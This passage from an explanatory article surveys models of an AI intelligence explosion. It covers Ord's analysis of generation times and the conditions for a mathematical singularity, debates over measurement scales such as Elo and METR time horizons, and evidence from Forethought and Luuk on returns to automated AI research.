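*r* = 1 + *λ* − *β*.

Here *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is Thorstad's concern. *λ* measures how much extra researchers add, and is at most 1 because people working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With *λ* at 0.7, growth accelerates if *β* is 0.5 (*r* = 1.2) but is slower than exponential if *β* is 0.9 (*r* = 0.8). Based on the figures for Moore's law, *β* for computer chips was only about a fifth of *λ*, so *r* would be above 1 if computers could do all the work and factories did not slow progress.

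Ord points out that this model describes a growing amount of AI labour of the same quality, not an intelligence explosion. It uses efficiency because efficiency is easier to measure than intelligence. Real machines would presumably become both more efficient and more intelligent, so he regards the model as a possible lower bound.

He also shows that growth can be faster than exponential while capability stays finite at every date. This happens, for instance, if the speed of growth is *A* log *A*. Kurzweil, though associated with the word "singularity", preferred an equation of this kind and doubted that a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

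### The time one generation takes

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, with each small gain immediately helping to produce the next. Real AI systems improve in steps, because developers have to design, train and test a new model before it can help build its successor. Ord calls the time each round takes the generation time, and argues that most earlier work has neglected it.

If every generation takes the same time, capability can't become infinite by any date, however large the steps are. When *r* is 2, capability in the continuous equation starts at 1 and becomes infinite after one unit of time. With separate steps, each machine adds the square of its capability, so the series runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806. This growth is extremely fast, but every value is finite, and only a finite number of steps fit into any period.

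Capability can become infinite only if infinitely many generations fit into a finite time, which requires the generation time to shrink towards zero. It also has to shrink quickly enough. If successive generations take 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year, the total time has no limit. If they take 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year, it never exceeds two years. Ord proves that a true mathematical singularity needs two conditions and no others:

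1. The generation times add up to a finite total.
2. The gains in capability add up without limit.

The gains don't have to grow, and can even shrink, provided that their sum has no limit.

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a simple example in 1985. Computers double in speed every two years while people do the research. Then AI systems take over the research, and they run on the computers they improve. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third half a year, and so on:

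2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4.

After four years, the speed of computers becomes infinite.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than half a year, because factories need that long to produce a new chip. The third doubling still takes half a year, but so does every later one. The table compares computer speeds in each case.

| Years since the start | People do the research | AI does it, no minimum time | AI does it, minimum half a year |
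|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | infinite | 16 |
| 6 | 8 | – | 256 |
| 10 | 32 | – | 65,536 |

With a minimum time per generation, computer speed grows exponentially instead of becoming infinite, quadrupling each year. By the tenth year, computers are still about two thousand times faster than they would be if people had done the research. A minimum generation time therefore rules out a singularity in the mathematical sense, but it is a weak objection to the forecast that machines will far surpass people.

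Ord thinks there is very likely a minimum time between generations. AI could redesign its own scaffolding, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds, but the gains are limited while the model stays the same. Better training methods take months to test, and developing a replacement for the most advanced chip-making machines might take decades. He suggests an explosion could have several phases. Growth would accelerate as AI took over the work and generation times fell. Once those times could fall no further, growth would settle into a faster exponential, then eventually level off as the system approached a limit.

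That limit need not be the highest possible intelligence. Ord notes that an explosion might stop earlier because of the kind of hardware or neural network in use, training data that lack information about many subjects, or some weakness in the AI that started it. Two explosions that began differently might therefore end at different levels.

### Chess ratings and other scales

Some of the evidence for diminishing returns depends on how people measure progress. Thorstad cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, weather forecasting and other tasks. He adds that the number of transistors in the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, and doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

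Chess and Go ratings use the Elo scale, in which a difference of *d* points gives the stronger player odds of

10^(*d*/400) to 1,

if we ignore draws. A lead of 400 points, for example, means odds of 10 to 1. A program that gains 50 points every year improves linearly on this scale. But its odds against an opponent of fixed strength rise by about a third every year, which is exponential growth. Ord concludes that it is unclear which description of progress in chess is better.

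This weakens Thorstad's argument from ratings, but it doesn't help those who expect an explosion, since they need a scale too. Thorstad invites them to propose one and to explain why a large increase on it would give a machine great power over the world. Changing the scale also doesn't change how much computing power progress requires. If each extra 50 points requires twice as much computing power, a developer needs just as much for the same improvement measured on another scale.

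If a quantity grows without limit by some date, so does its logarithm. Switching from an ordinary scale to a logarithmic one therefore doesn't change whether growth meets Ord's conditions for a singularity, even though it turns exponential growth into linear growth.

Two measures of the same progress can show different trends when one has a maximum and the other doesn't. Suppose a machine fails once in every 10 attempts, then once in 100, then once in 1,000. Its average number of attempts per failure rises tenfold each time, but its success rate only rises from 90 to 99 to 99.9 per cent. If it stopped failing, the first measure would become infinite and the second would reach 100 per cent. Ord applies this to the time horizon measured by the research organisation METR, which is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete with a given reliability. Even an infinite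 time horizon would mean only that a system was perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer task in the test. It might still be poor at learning from few examples or at having original ideas.

### Evidence on the strength of the loop

Measuring how much research effort each improvement in AI has taken would be the most direct way to settle the dispute. The question is clearest for software. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes two possible outcomes when better AI software does more of the research to improve it. Each doubling comes sooner than the last if the returns exceed a certain threshold, but below it each takes longer and the loop dies out.

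Suppose AI does all the research and each doubling of the total effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2ˢ. The threshold is then *s* = 1, above which each doubling of effort takes less time than the last. If *s* is 1.2 and one doubling takes 12 months, the next takes about 10.4 months and the one after that 9.1. If *s* is 0.8, the next two take 13.8 and 15.8 months. A fairly small difference in *s* leads to opposite results, so *s* would have to be measured quite accurately to tell which to expect.

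Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that the returns are probably high enough. In its model, the first systems that can fully automate AI development could produce dramatically better ones within months, without any new chips. A fixed amount of computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training a new generation of models could take months. It predicts that both of these major obstacles will slow progress, but identifies plausible ways round them. This is a serious reply to Thorstad because it accepts diminishing returns and argues that the loop can overcome them. But the model assumes full automation. Past progress in software came from human researchers with rapidly growing supplies of computing power, so it is hard to tell how much of that progress extra thinking alone would have produced.

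Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, gives more weight to experiments. In his simulations, a researcher picks one hypothesis after another to test. With probability *β* (a different quantity from the *β* in the growth equation) the researcher picks the best one available, and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction *q* of the hypotheses are useful, the chance of picking a useful one is

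*β* + (1 − *β*)*q*.

If one hypothesis in ten is useful, a superintelligent researcher with a *β* of 0.9 makes progress 4.8 times as fast as an ordinary researcher with a *β* of 0.1. If one in a hundred is useful, the advantage rises to 8.3 times, but it can never exceed 9, the ratio between the two values of *β*. Progress also depends on how long each test takes. When tests took a hundred times longer, even a researcher who always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time to finish instead of 9.4.

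Luuk's ceiling follows largely from his assumptions. In his model, intelligence affects only the choice of hypothesis. A more intelligent researcher can't invent a cheaper test, learn more from each result or run several tests at once. The ceiling also depends on how good the ordinary researcher is, and it would be 900 if that researcher's *β* were 0.001. The result about slow tests is more convincing, since choosing experiments more skillfully doesn't make them finish sooner. Luuk accepts that his bottleneck is weaker in purely digital fields. AI research is mostly digital, and many of its experiments are short, but those that involve training a large model can last for months.

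Even if AI did all of the research, new models might appear no faster than before if training took the same time and used the same scarce chips. Measuring AI's share of the research is therefore not enough, and Ord recommends that companies also measure generation times. He suggests that governments could require companies to report these figures, and mentions in particular the time for a model's initial training and the time for its later practice on problems with checkable answers.

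Even good measurements of returns in one period would be limited evidence about later periods. Thorstad objects that Chalmers's example of Turing comes from a single moment early in the history of computing, and so can't show that high returns will last. Ord's mathematics supports this objection, but the same problem affects sceptics who rely on low returns, since these could later give way to higher ones. Whether capability becomes infinite by a finite date depends on the whole future course of growth. If capability grew by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third, this would count as the start of a singularity in many models, but if the pattern continued, capability would remain finite at every date. Ord still counts high measured returns as some evidence for an explosion and low returns as some evidence against one.

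He also warns that research could become dangerously fast without an explosion. If AI sped up progress tenfold without otherwise changing its course, each year would bring as much progress as people alone would have made in a decade. Bottlenecks and diminishing returns might prevent a runaway process but still allow a speed-up of that size.
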